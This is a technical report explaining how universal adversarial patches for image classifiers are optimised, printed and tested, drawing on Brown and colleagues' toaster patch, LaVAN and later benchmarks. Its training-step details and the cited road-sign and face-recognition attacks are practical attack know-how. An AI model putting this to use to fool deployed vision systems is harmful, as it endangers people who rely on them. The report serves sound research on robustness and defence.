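# Universal adversarial patches for image classifiers: how they are made, printed and disguised

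## Image classifiers and adversarial examples before the patch

An adversarial patch is a printable image that makes an image classifier output a class the attacker chose, whatever else is in the scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) placed a patch printed as a sticker on a table beside a banana, and the classifier's output changed from "banana" to "toaster".

The adversarial patch came after about four years of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Most of that work studied changes too faint to notice, but the patch is plainly visible.

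### From pixels to class probabilities

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 numbers. The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps in sequence using millions of adjustable weights. Most were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

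The network turns the pixels into one score per class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. They always add up to 100%, so raising the probability of "toaster" lowers the total for the other classes. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

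During training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. These rates of change make up the gradient, which the program uses to adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker can use the same calculus but keep the weights fixed, calculating how a small change in each pixel value would affect the probability of some class. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to raise or lower that probability.

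Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that changing an image in a single step is often enough to make a network misclassify it. Their fast gradient sign method raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount, ε, choosing for each the direction that increases the network's error on the correct class. In a famous example, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) reproduce in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a network labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after its pixel values changed by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

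Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such small changes to the way they add up across the inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. If each input moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε*mn*. Take modest, made-up values of 1/255 for ε, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.01 for the average weight. With the 150,528 inputs of the picture above, the score rises by about 5.9, which multiplies the odds of that class by roughly 365. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for this effect to matter. An attack designed for linear models also works on deep networks, which is decent evidence for their view.

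### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses "white-box" for an attacker who has full knowledge of the model's internals and training data. A black-box attacker lacks the internals but may be able to submit images and see the resulting labels, perhaps only a limited number of times.

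Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples for deep networks in 2013, found that an example made against one network often fools another with a different design or different training data. Because of this effect, called transfer, a black-box attacker can build an attack on their own network and try it on someone else's.

### The standard attack

Attackers of this period worked under a limit on how much the altered image could differ from the original, so they needed a measure of distance. Suppose an image has only three grey pixels, with values 100, 150 and 200, and the attacker changes them to 103, 146 and 200. The changes are 3, −4 and 0.

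- The L-infinity distance is the largest single change, here 4.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5.

L-infinity doesn't depend on how many pixels change. If all three pixels change by 4, L-infinity is still 4, while L2 rises to 6.9. So a limit on L-infinity lets an attacker change the whole image, as long as each pixel changes only slightly. It also rules out anything like a sticker, since turning one black pixel white already gives a distance of 255.

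The standard targeted attack, as Brown and colleagues describe it, starts from an image *x* and a target class $\hat{y}$, the label the attacker wants, and looks for the altered image $\hat{x}$ that solves

$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; \log P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The goal is to find an image that makes the target class as probable as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The logarithm does not change which image is best, but it keeps the gradient useful when the target's probability starts close to zero, as it usually does.

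In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) describe a simple way to push an image classifier towards a target class. Each step computes the gradient of the target's log-probability, adds 1 to each pixel value where the gradient is positive and subtracts 1 where it is negative, then limits each value's total change to ε. For ε = 16, they took 20 steps. Their target was the class the network rated least likely for the image, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet tend to produce uninteresting mistakes, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. On 102 random images, with ε = 16, the method cut the accuracy of Inception v3, a widely used Google network, from 79.4% to 1.0%.

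### Why the changes were small

The focus on small changes is partly historical. The field began with the finding that a network can give different labels to two images that look the same to a person, and Gilmer and colleagues trace the later focus to that surprise. Goodfellow and colleagues also give a principled reason, which is that no sensible classifier should respond to a change too small for the camera or file format to record. A small ε also keeps the correct label the same. The picture still shows a panda, so "gibbon" is certainly wrong, and nobody has to check thousands of altered images.

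It is a weak model of what real attackers do, though. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used these distances in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) while conceding that none of them measures human perception perfectly. Justin Gilmer and colleagues go further and say that papers on defences had mostly been studying "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. One of their counterexamples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate the changes. Gilmer also co-wrote the patch paper, so this is not an independent judgement of the patch, but the boxing example does not depend on his independence.

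### What printed attacks had shown by 2017

The standard attack assumes the attacker can give the classifier a file with exact pixel values, but an attacker facing a camera can only change what is in front of it. Three properties matter for such an attacker. A targeted attack produces one chosen label. A universal attack works on images and scenes that were not used to make it. A robust attack still works when moved, resized or rotated. By late 2017 researchers had achieved each of these properties, but they had not combined all three in something an attacker could print.

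Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and fed the cropped photographs to Inception v3. With the one-step method at ε = 16, the network classified 36.4% of the adversarial photographs correctly, against 79.8% of the clean ones, so much of the effect survived. The targeted method, which takes repeated small steps, did much worse. Accuracy on its images was 1.0% when the network was given the original files but 60.0% when it was given photographs, compared with 71.1% for clean photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that repeated small steps find subtle patterns that the printer and camera destroy. They counted wrong labels rather than hits on the target, so the experiment does not establish that a targeted attack works on paper. They also pointed the phone roughly straight at the page.

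Later work suggests that faint changes failed in print at least partly because of how they were computed. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure and found that ordinary faint changes stopped working once printed, but changes computed to account for printing often reduced accuracy to zero without altering any pixel by more than 16 levels out of 255.

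In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured this problem for face recognition. In image files, faint changes averaging 1.7 levels per pixel across the whole face fooled their networks every time. But printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, much larger than the changes themselves. They therefore changed fewer pixels by larger amounts, using printed coloured eyeglass frames that covered about 6% of the image. They computed the colours from a set of photographs of the wearer so that the frames would still work when the pose changed slightly.

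Three of the researchers wore the frames. They succeeded in impersonating a particular person in 16% to 100% of photographs, depending on the pair; one network misidentified a 41-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 88% of the time. Sharif and colleagues also ran a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service, using only image files, and needed between 25 and 134 queries per impersonation on average. The frames are targeted and physical, but they are far from universal and only mildly robust, because the researchers made each pair for one face, kept the wearer at a fixed distance from the camera, and worked in a room without outside windows.

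Attacks on road signs must be more robust, because the distance and angle between a moving car and the sign keep changing. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) photographed signs under varied conditions, added artificial variations, and computed one pattern intended to work across all of them. They applied it to a real stop sign as a handful of black and white stickers. Their classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

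These figures need some discounting because Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves, it could recognize only 17 signs, and they cropped each picture by hand. With looser, partly random cropping, the targeted rate fell to about 70%. The 2018 version of the paper also reports that Inception v3 labelled a microwave oven with a sticker on it "phone" from nine of ten test positions. That sticker is probably the closest to the toaster sticker, but they computed it for one microwave, just as they computed the others for one sign, and did not try to make a sticker that would work next to any object.

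Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, took robustness furthest. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimizes a pattern for its average result over many random changes of position, size, angle and background, so that it does not depend on any single view. They applied it to the surface colours of 3D-printed objects, with target classes picked at random. Inception v3 labelled a printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and "turtle" in only 2, and it labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100. The attack was targeted, physical and robust, but the attacker had to manufacture the object, and a pattern made for one object could not be used on a different one.

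The missing property existed elsewhere, in digital form. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern *v* that changes the label of most images when added to them:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the network's label for image *x*, ξ caps the size of the pattern (measured by the L2 or L-infinity norm), and 1 − δ is the share of images the attacker wants to fool. The procedure goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, the procedure finds the smallest addition that would change the label, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result back within the cap.

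The patterns were computed from 10,000 images and could change each pixel value by at most 10 levels. They changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled one network on over 30% of new images. A pattern computed on the VGG-19 network also fooled each of five other networks at least 53% of the time.

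But the attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker cannot choose the label. Most images were assigned to a few "dominant labels" that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had not chosen. Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary tests that such patterns are not inherently robust to being transformed. The pattern also changes every pixel of the image, which is easy in a file but impractical for someone who can only put an object in front of a camera. Brown and colleagues made a printable universal attack possible by removing the limit on how much a pixel may change and confining the change to one part of the picture.

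## How a patch is trained to be targeted, universal and robust

A standard attack makes small changes to a particular image. In a patch attack, the attacker can change pixels without limit, but needs one small picture that produces the target class in photographs that haven't been taken yet, wherever it appears in the frame. Brown and colleagues train the patch with a single objective, separate parts of which make it targeted, universal and robust.

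### The three properties

The basic test is to paste the patch onto an image, run the classifier and check which class ranks first. A targeted patch succeeds only if that class is the one the attacker chose in advance. Testing universality requires new images, and testing robustness requires varying the patch's position, size and angle. A patch can have one property without another. For example, Eykholt and colleagues' microwave sticker was robust but not universal.

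Universality and robustness are also matters of degree. Wiyatno and colleagues define a universal attack as one that confuses the model on all or most inputs, without specifying how many count as "most". To judge how universal a patch is, a reader needs its success rate and a description of the test images. Judging its robustness also requires the range of positions, sizes and angles.

The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks depends on the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a patch will rarely make a classifier answer "toaster" by accident. But Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, attack classifiers with only two classes, person and non-person, so any wrong answer is the other class and a targeted attack is the same as an untargeted one. Having two classes also makes it easy to inflate the success rate, because about half the test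 images may already belong to the target class. *craft_attack_patch.py*, an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' code to skin photographs, avoids this by testing each patch only on images from the other class.

### Pasting the patch onto an image

Brown and colleagues write the pasting step as an operator, A(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*), which takes a patch *p*, an image *x*, a location *l* and a transformation *t*, such as a rotation or a change of size. The operator applies *t* to the patch, then places the result on the image at *l*. This produces an ordinary image that any classifier can take as input.

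The version that Brown and colleagues presented at a workshop in December 2017 spells out the pasting with a mask:

$$\hat{x} = t(m \odot z) + t(1-m) \odot x$$

Here *z* is the patch, the mask *m* is a grid that holds 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If we ignore *t* for now, a pixel with the value 250 in the patch and 40 in the photograph becomes 1 × 250 + 0 × 40 = 250 if the mask is 1, and stays 40 if the mask is 0. The patch therefore replaces the part of the photograph it covers, as a real sticker does.

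The universal patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were added to the photograph's pixels, so the result depended on the scene. For example, adding 10 to a pixel gives 50 if its value was 40, but 110 if it was 100. A patch replaces the pixels instead, so the classifier receives the same pixels inside the patch whatever the scene, apart from the effects of *t*. This presumably makes universality easier to achieve, but does not guarantee it, because the classifier also receives the rest of the picture.

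A program that follows the formula exactly as written shrinks the grid 1 − *m*, which leaves empty space around it. If the program fills that space with zeros, it erases the scene around the patch. The notebook that Brown and colleagues released with their code avoids this by shrinking *m* first and then subtracting the result from 1.

The notebook also uses a soft circular mask instead of a strict grid of zeros and ones. With coordinates *u* and *v* running from −1 to 1 across the patch, the mask inside the circle is

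$$m(u,v) = 1 - (u^2+v^2)^{40}$$

The patch blends into the photograph over a thin rim. It supplies about 98% of each pixel's value at 95% of the radius, about 55% at 99%, and none at the edge.

### The objective

With the operator in hand, the whole method fits on one line:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Each image *x* comes from a training set *X*, each transformation *t* from a distribution *T*, and each location *l* from a distribution *L*. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over random draws from all three. The attacker looks for the patch that gives the target class $\hat{y}$ the highest average log-probability. Eight years later *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a paper on defending against patches, restated the objective unchanged.

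The fixed label $\hat{y}$ makes the patch targeted. For an untargeted patch, the attacker would replace $\hat{y}$ with each image's correct label and minimise the objective instead of maximising it. Averaging over images makes the patch universal, because a pattern that relies on one background scores badly on the others. Averaging over locations and transformations makes it robust, because a pattern that relies on one location or transformation also scores badly on the others.

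There is good evidence that the averaging helps a patch work in new positions and on new images. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, first made patches without it. They adjusted a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture, for up to 10,000 steps, using one image and one location near a corner. Most of these patches fooled Inception v3 in their original positions, but moving one by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. The patches also failed on other images unless a wide border of the old image was moved with them.

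Karmon and colleagues then drew a random image from a set of 100 and a random location at every training step. The new patches worked on images outside that set and at most positions in them. Because the experiment varied images and locations together, it can't separate the effect of averaging over images from that of averaging over locations, but it shows how brittle a patch is without either.

Papers do not always distinguish averaging over images from averaging over transformations. The formal objective in the workshop version averages only over transformations, although its text describes training on a variety of images. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which trains patches against an object detector (a model that finds and labels each object in a picture), credits the random transformations with making the patch universal. Its training loop also adds new images, and under the definitions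 used here, those images make the patch universal. Athalye and colleagues clearly distinguish a universal perturbation, which works across images, from their own method, which makes one image or object work across transformations.

### One training step

The notebook stores the patch as a 299 × 299 pixel colour image. Pixel values run from −1 to 1 and all start at 0, so the first patch is plain mid-grey.

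1. Draw a batch of training photographs at random.
2. For each photograph, draw a patch width between 0.1 and 1.0 of the image width. Then draw a position that keeps the patch inside the frame, and an angle of up to 22.5 degrees either way.
3. Resize, turn and paste the patch, and cut off any pixel values outside the valid range.
4. Run the classifier, take the negative logarithm of the target's probability for each picture, and average these numbers. This average is the loss.
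5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch, and change the patch in the direction that lowers the loss. The classifier's weights and the photographs stay as they were.

For a single network, the notebook repeats this 500 times with a learning rate of 5, so each step moves every patch value by five times its gradient.

Suppose the patch covers 10% of the image. A circle with that area has a diameter of 2√(0.10/π), or about 0.357 of the image width, which is 107 pixels out of 299. That leaves 192 pixels of free space, so the centre of the patch can lie up to 96 pixels from the middle of the image, horizontally and vertically. Say that three such placements on three photographs give the target class these made-up probabilities:

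| Placement | Probability of target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Third | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 1.80 |

The third placement accounts for about 85% of the total loss, so the next update will mostly adjust the patch to fix that failure and will do little to raise 0.9 towards 1.

The logarithm in the training objective makes training focus on the placement where the patch fails. Brown and colleagues describe the training in one caption as raising the expected probability of the target class, but their formula uses the expected log-probability. With the log, the gradient with respect to the target's score has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the target's probability. This is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 for the three placements. With the plain probability, the size would be *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.09, 0.25 and about 0.01. The failed placement would then supply only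 3% of the total, and training would mostly improve the placements that already worked.

At the start, every placement is a failure. The notebook's first recorded loss for ResNet-50, a widely used network, is 15.8, which corresponds to a toaster probability of about one in eight million. A method that maximised the plain probability would get almost no signal from such a patch. By step 450 the loss had fallen to 3.3, or about one in 27. (These are geometric means, because the loss averages logarithms.)

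The disadvantage of the logarithm is that it also gives a lot of weight to placements that may be hopeless, such as a patch 30 pixels wide on a busy photograph. This is probably one reason the recorded losses never settle. For VGG-16, the loss was 1.4 at step 350 and 5.2 at step 400. Each loss is computed on a fresh batch, and a batch with many small patches will have a much higher loss than one with large patches.

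Small patches are a minority in training. The notebook draws the patch's width uniformly, and area grows with the square of the width, so the average placement covers about 29% of the image. Only about 29% of placements cover less than a tenth of it. According to a comment in the code, a very wide range of sizes worked well in practice.

The notebook's success rates measure how well a patch works at new positions, sizes and angles, but not in new scenes. For licensing reasons, the notebook comes with a handful of ImageNet-like pictures instead of real ImageNet images, and it uses them for both training and testing. The paper's experiments used test images chosen at random from ImageNet, so this weakness applies only to the public demonstration.

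### Which changes a patch can survive

The averaging over transformations is a variant of expectation over transformation, the method that Athalye and colleagues developed for their printed turtle. In its original form the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \varepsilon$$

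where *d* measures how different two images look. At each step, the program draws new transformations, and the average gradient over those draws stands in for the true average. Brown and colleagues kept the first part and dropped the limit on visual difference. They also apply *t* to the patch alone, so the photograph behind it stays upright and at its normal size.

Before printing anything, Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 flat ImageNet images, each with a random target class. They applied 1,000 new random transformations to each altered image, and the network classified the results as the target class 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the figure was 83.4%. The test transformations came from the same distribution as those used in training, and Athalye and colleagues state that the method guarantees nothing outside that distribution.

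A patch is trained to be robust to a chosen list of changes, and these lists differ a good deal. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), for instance, published ten patches for testing classifiers and kept their size fixed during training.

| Source | Size | Rotation | Position | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | 0.9 to 1.4 times | ±22.5° | Anywhere in the frame | Brightness, noise |
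| Brown and colleagues, notebook | 0.1 to 1.0 of image width | ±22.5° | Anywhere in the frame | None |
| Karmon and colleagues | Fixed | None | Anywhere in the frame | None |
| Pintor and colleagues | Fixed | ±22.5° | Up to 68 pixels from the centre on each axis | None |
| Cools and colleagues | 0.25 to 1.25 times | ±20° | Random | Shear, brightness, contrast, noise, creases |

Karmon and colleagues' patches are universal but robust only to movement. They were not trained to withstand even a few degrees of tilt. Brown and colleagues' patch was not trained for sideways views or changes of lighting, which matter once a printer and camera are involved. Their appendix also acknowledges a limit on rotation, advising readers to keep the printable toaster sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

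An attacker can't train a patch to withstand every imaginable change. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger alteration of the image, and in the extreme case no solution exists. For example, no pattern could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value. Each pixel in a patch can change by any amount, so a patch that must withstand more transformations mostly has to be larger. Brown and colleagues compare the size of a patch with that of a one-pixel attack by Jiawei Su and colleagues. Changing one pixel of a 32 by 32 image, 0.1% of the total, was enough to fool a network on most images, but that attack was untargeted and fitted the pixel to each image separately. A targeted patch that works on all images and in all positions has to be far larger.

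### Training on one network or on five

The objective so far involves one network, and a patch made this way may exploit quirks that other networks lack. Brown and colleagues therefore also trained a single patch on five ImageNet networks at once: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. With *M* networks the objective becomes

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log P_m(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\Big]$$

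where $P_m$ is the probability from network *m*. The logarithm has the same effect as before. If four networks answer "toaster" with a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.01, the fifth supplies over 90% of the loss. The patch has to use features that influence all five.

A patch can be trained against several networks in two ways. Pintor and colleagues add up the gradients from their three networks and then update the patch once. The notebook updates the patch on one network at a time, resizing it as needed because two of its five networks take images 299 pixels wide and the other three take 224. A full run of 1,000 rounds, or 5,000 updates, took 63 minutes. The notebook is meant to run on a free cloud processor, so cost is not much of an obstacle for an attacker.

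A patch trained on an ensemble of networks is still a white-box attack if the attacker tests it on one of those networks. In the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues trained the toaster sticker on five networks, placed it beside a banana and photographed the scene for VGG-16, one of the five. The sticker changed VGG-16's output from 97% "banana" to 99% "toaster", but this doesn't show whether it would fool a classifier the attacker has never had access to.

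For a black-box test, Brown and colleagues trained the patch on four networks and tried it on a fifth. In the notebook, the fifth is VGG-19, and the four include VGG-16, which has the same design and differs mainly in having three fewer layers. Transfer between such similar networks is a rather easy test, so success is weaker evidence that the patch works on unfamiliar systems than the term "black-box" suggests.

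Pintor and colleagues' work suggests that an attacker needs few photographs. They optimised each patch on only 20 images, each from a different class, and then tested it on 5,000 others. They left out images of the target class, since a picture of a cup is of very little use in training a "cup" patch. As expected, the patches worked best against the three networks used in training, but they also had some effect on many of the other networks tested.

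### A photograph of a real toaster

A printed photograph of a toaster, made without any optimisation, is a targeted patch if the classifier outputs "toaster", and it may also be universal and robust to some degree. Training maximises the probability of "toaster", and nothing in that objective prevents the patch from becoming a picture of a toaster. To some extent, this happens. According to the workshop version, the patches sometimes resemble the target class, and Karmon and colleagues noticed fur, eyes and overall shapes from the target classes in theirs.

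Whether "toaster" would be a wrong answer is also debatable. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but a photograph of a banana next to a picture of a toaster could reasonably be labeled as either.

Brown and colleagues used a toaster photograph as a control to check whether a patch works only because it resembles the target. In the notebook, the photograph, at half the width of the image, made "toaster" the top answer of Inception v3 on one picture out of 16. A trained patch of the same width did so for Xception on 15 out of 16. The samples are tiny and the networks differ, but such a large gap is hard to explain by resemblance alone. It seems fair to require that an adversarial patch work much better than an ordinary photograph of the target at the same size.

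*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) uses a stricter test, which counts a patch as disguised only if the network does not give it the target label when it appears on its own. This screens out plain pictures of the target, but Brown and colleagues' toaster patch would probably fail too, because it was trained to produce the label "toaster" even at its largest size, where it covers 79% of the image. The test suits patches meant to look like something else, but for an undisguised patch, the comparison with a real toaster is more informative.

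### A patch that works on one class only

A second awkward case is a patch that makes a classifier label coffee mugs as "chocolate sauce" but doesn't change how it labels anything else. The patch works on new photographs of mugs, so it isn't tied to one image, but it doesn't work on most inputs. Benz, Zhang and colleagues tried to build attacks of this kind in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), and they acknowledge that these attacks are not strictly universal.

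Benz and colleagues' results suggest that the difficulty lies in limiting such an attack to the chosen class. They began with faint patterns spread over the whole image. A pattern trained to move images of one class to the target, with no constraint on other classes, also moved 74.5% of images from the other ImageNet classes, on average over four pairs of classes on ResNet-50. The pattern had become universal even though its training did not average over varied scenes. To suppress this effect, they added a second term to the loss that penalises any change in the network's original predictions on the other classes. The patterns then moved about 75% of images in the chosen class and 16% of the rest.

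Patches were harder to contain. Benz and colleagues made three circular ones for VGG-16, with the same penalty in place:

| Intended change | Success on that class | Other images moved to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer to hummingbird | 80.0% | 42.7% |
| Screwdriver to go-kart | 92.0% | 44.9% |
| Coffee mug to chocolate sauce | 96.0% | 41.6% |

Their photographs of printed patches show other objects keeping their correct labels, but with rates above 40%, those must be the favourable cases. Three patches on one network are limited evidence, but like the faint patterns, they suggest that a strong patch tends to work on scenes its maker never intended. It is therefore sensible to name the set of images over which each patch is universal. The third is universal over photographs of coffee mugs and partly effective beyond them.

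### A patch that works in one corner only

If the attacker always pastes the patch in the bottom right corner during training, *L* contains a single location. The patch can be targeted and universal, but it isn't robust. This may not matter to an attacker who edits image files, but it matters a lot for a sticker on a table, since any movement of the camera moves the patch within the frame.

Testing a patch in one fixed corner can't reveal this weakness. Karmon and colleagues measured universality by testing their patches in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. They separately measured robustness to position by sliding the patches across the images two pixels at a time. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, tested position on a much larger scale, using patches from Pintor and colleagues' set and a grid of 12,544 positions. They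 propose measuring the share of images on which a patch works at more than a chosen fraction *q* of positions, which fits the definition of robustness well. A patch that works only in one corner would score well when *q* is near zero, but its score would drop sharply at higher values of *q*.

Kimhi and colleagues' figures also show how much choosing the best position can raise a patch's success rate. A "plate" patch 50 pixels wide, on images 224 pixels wide, made ResNet-50 give a wrong label at some position on 84% of images, but at a random position on only 39%. They count any wrong label as a success, so neither figure measures a targeted attack, and in some cases the patch may just have hidden the object. Still, only the random-position rate measures how well a patch works across positions, which is what Brown and colleagues' objective trains for.

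## How success depends on size, position, target class and model

Patches trained with much the same objective have made the target class the top prediction on anywhere from under 1% to nearly 100% of test images, depending on the patch's size and position, the target class and the network. The results below come from digital tests, in which researchers paste the patch into image files or rendered scenes.

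### Success against size in the 2017 experiment

Brown and colleagues compared four conditions: a patch trained and tested on one ImageNet network, a patch trained on all five networks with its success rate averaged over them, a black-box patch trained on four networks and tested on the held-out fifth, and the toaster photograph. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet images.

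The paper gives its results only as curves, so any number quoted from this experiment is read off a plot. Karmon and colleagues read the white-box curves as showing that a patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. The toaster picture did far worse than the trained patches.

With 400 images, the sampling error is about ±3 percentage points at a success rate of 90% and about ±5 points at 50%, which is small enough to show the overall shape of a curve. Averaging over five networks loses more information, since an average of 90% could mean 90% on each network, or 100% on four and 50% on the fifth.

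The notebook that Brown and colleagues released does print some exact rates, for patches half as wide as the image, which cover about 20% of its area. But each rate comes from only 16 pictures:

| What they pasted | Network tested | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch trained on the same network | Xception | 15 of 16 | 70% to 99.8% |
| Patch trained on four other networks | VGG-19 | 14 of 16 | 62% to 98% |
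| Picture of a toaster | Inception v3 | 1 of 16 | 0.2% to 30% |

The notebook prints these as 93%, 87% and 6%. The first two are too close to tell apart with so few pictures, so they don't show that a patch works almost as well on an unseen network as on the one it was trained on.

### A patch covering 2% of the image

Karmon and colleagues reduced the patch to 2% of the image, largely by keeping its size and angle fixed and optimising it to fool only Inception v3. They also changed the objective they maximised from the target's log-probability to the target's score before the softmax minus the score of the class to be displaced, so that each step raised the first score and lowered the second.

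They made two versions of each patch. One kept its pixel values within the valid range. The other could go beyond it, for instance to a white brighter than white, which Karmon and colleagues compare to shining a flashlight into someone's eye. No image file or printer can reproduce the second version, so only the first is a realistic attack. They trained patches for 14 target classes and pasted each one in the bottom right corner of 100 new images:

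| Result | Valid pixel values | Unlimited pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Target ranks first | 74.1% | 89% |
| Target has a probability of at least 90% | 28.3% | 43% |
| Original label no longer ranks first | 78.9% | 100% |

The patches trained for a single image and position also had unlimited pixel values. They made the target class the top prediction in 91% of cases in their original positions, but failed when shifted by one pixel. Evidently, even unlimited pixel values don't make a patch robust to shifts if it stays in one position during training.

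The small gap between 91% and 89% also suggests that a patch can be made universal with little loss of success, at least when pixel values are unlimited. The network's confidence drops more. The target reached a probability of 90% in 79% of cases with the single-image patches, but in only 43% with the universal ones.

Brown and colleagues' patches were five times as large as those of Karmon and colleagues, who attribute the difference to the extra requirement that Brown's patches work at many sizes and angles.

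### Baseball and volcano

The 74.1% figure is an average over 14 targets, and results vary widely between them. Karmon and colleagues reported the average probability that Inception v3 gave each target, broken down by the class of the original image. Across about 40 original classes, the "baseball" patch averaged about 0.93, while the "volcano" patch averaged about 0.11 and did not exceed 0.49 for any of them. Both patches were the same size and had valid pixel values.

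Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that the difference lies in how each class is structured. A baseball has local structure, because its red stitching on white leather is distinctive even in a small square. The slopes and sky of a volcano form a global structure that fills most of a photograph, so a small square can hold only a miniature of it.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the other targets. "Monitor" averages about 0.16, nearly as low as "volcano", while "milk can" averages about 0.49, and it is hard to see why a monitor should be so much more global than a milk can. The limit on pixel values also matters. A "volcano" patch with unlimited values worked almost anywhere on a photograph of a gondola, so a small square can produce the label if its signal is strong enough.

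Attacks that add faint noise to the whole image show a similar spread. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested universal, targeted noise on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. Averaged over seven networks, the noise succeeded 93.6% of the time for "bicycle" and 40.5% for "road". The paper attributes this to some classes depending on features, such as colour, that are hard to imitate with noise. However, the rate for "road" was 14.6% on a ResNet and 93.1% on a vision transformer, so a target that is hard on one network may be easy on another.

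Success also depends on the original image. In Karmon and colleagues' test on images of academic gowns, the target "baseball" reached only 0.18, and no other target exceeded 0.02. But the 100 test images covered about 40 classes, so the academic gown results may rest on one or two photographs.

### Choosing the position

In tests by Kimhi and colleagues, the "electric guitar" patch depended more on position than the "plate" patch. Its success rate was 94% at the best position and 32% at a random one, compared with 84% and 39% for the plate. The guitar is therefore the better choice only if the attacker can control the patch's position.

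Finding the best position this way takes thousands of trials on the attacked network for every image. Kimhi and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs no access to that network. A separate segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to an object or the background, shows where the object is, and the attacker puts the patch where it covers the most of it. For the "plate" patch at 50 pixels, this gave:

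| Network | Random position | Over the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 43% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 39% |

(Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them.)

The gains are consistent but modest, and some may come just from the patch hiding the object. Testing plain grey squares in the same positions would show how much of the gain comes from that.

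More surprisingly, a "plate" patch only 10 pixels wide changed the label on 69% of images when placed at the best position. The paper gives the patch's area as about 2% of the image, but 100 pixels out of 50,176 is 0.2%. The 69% is weak evidence that a tiny sticker would work in practice, because it depends on searching for the best position separately for each image. At a random position, even a patch 25 pixels wide had a success rate of only 19% on ResNet-50.

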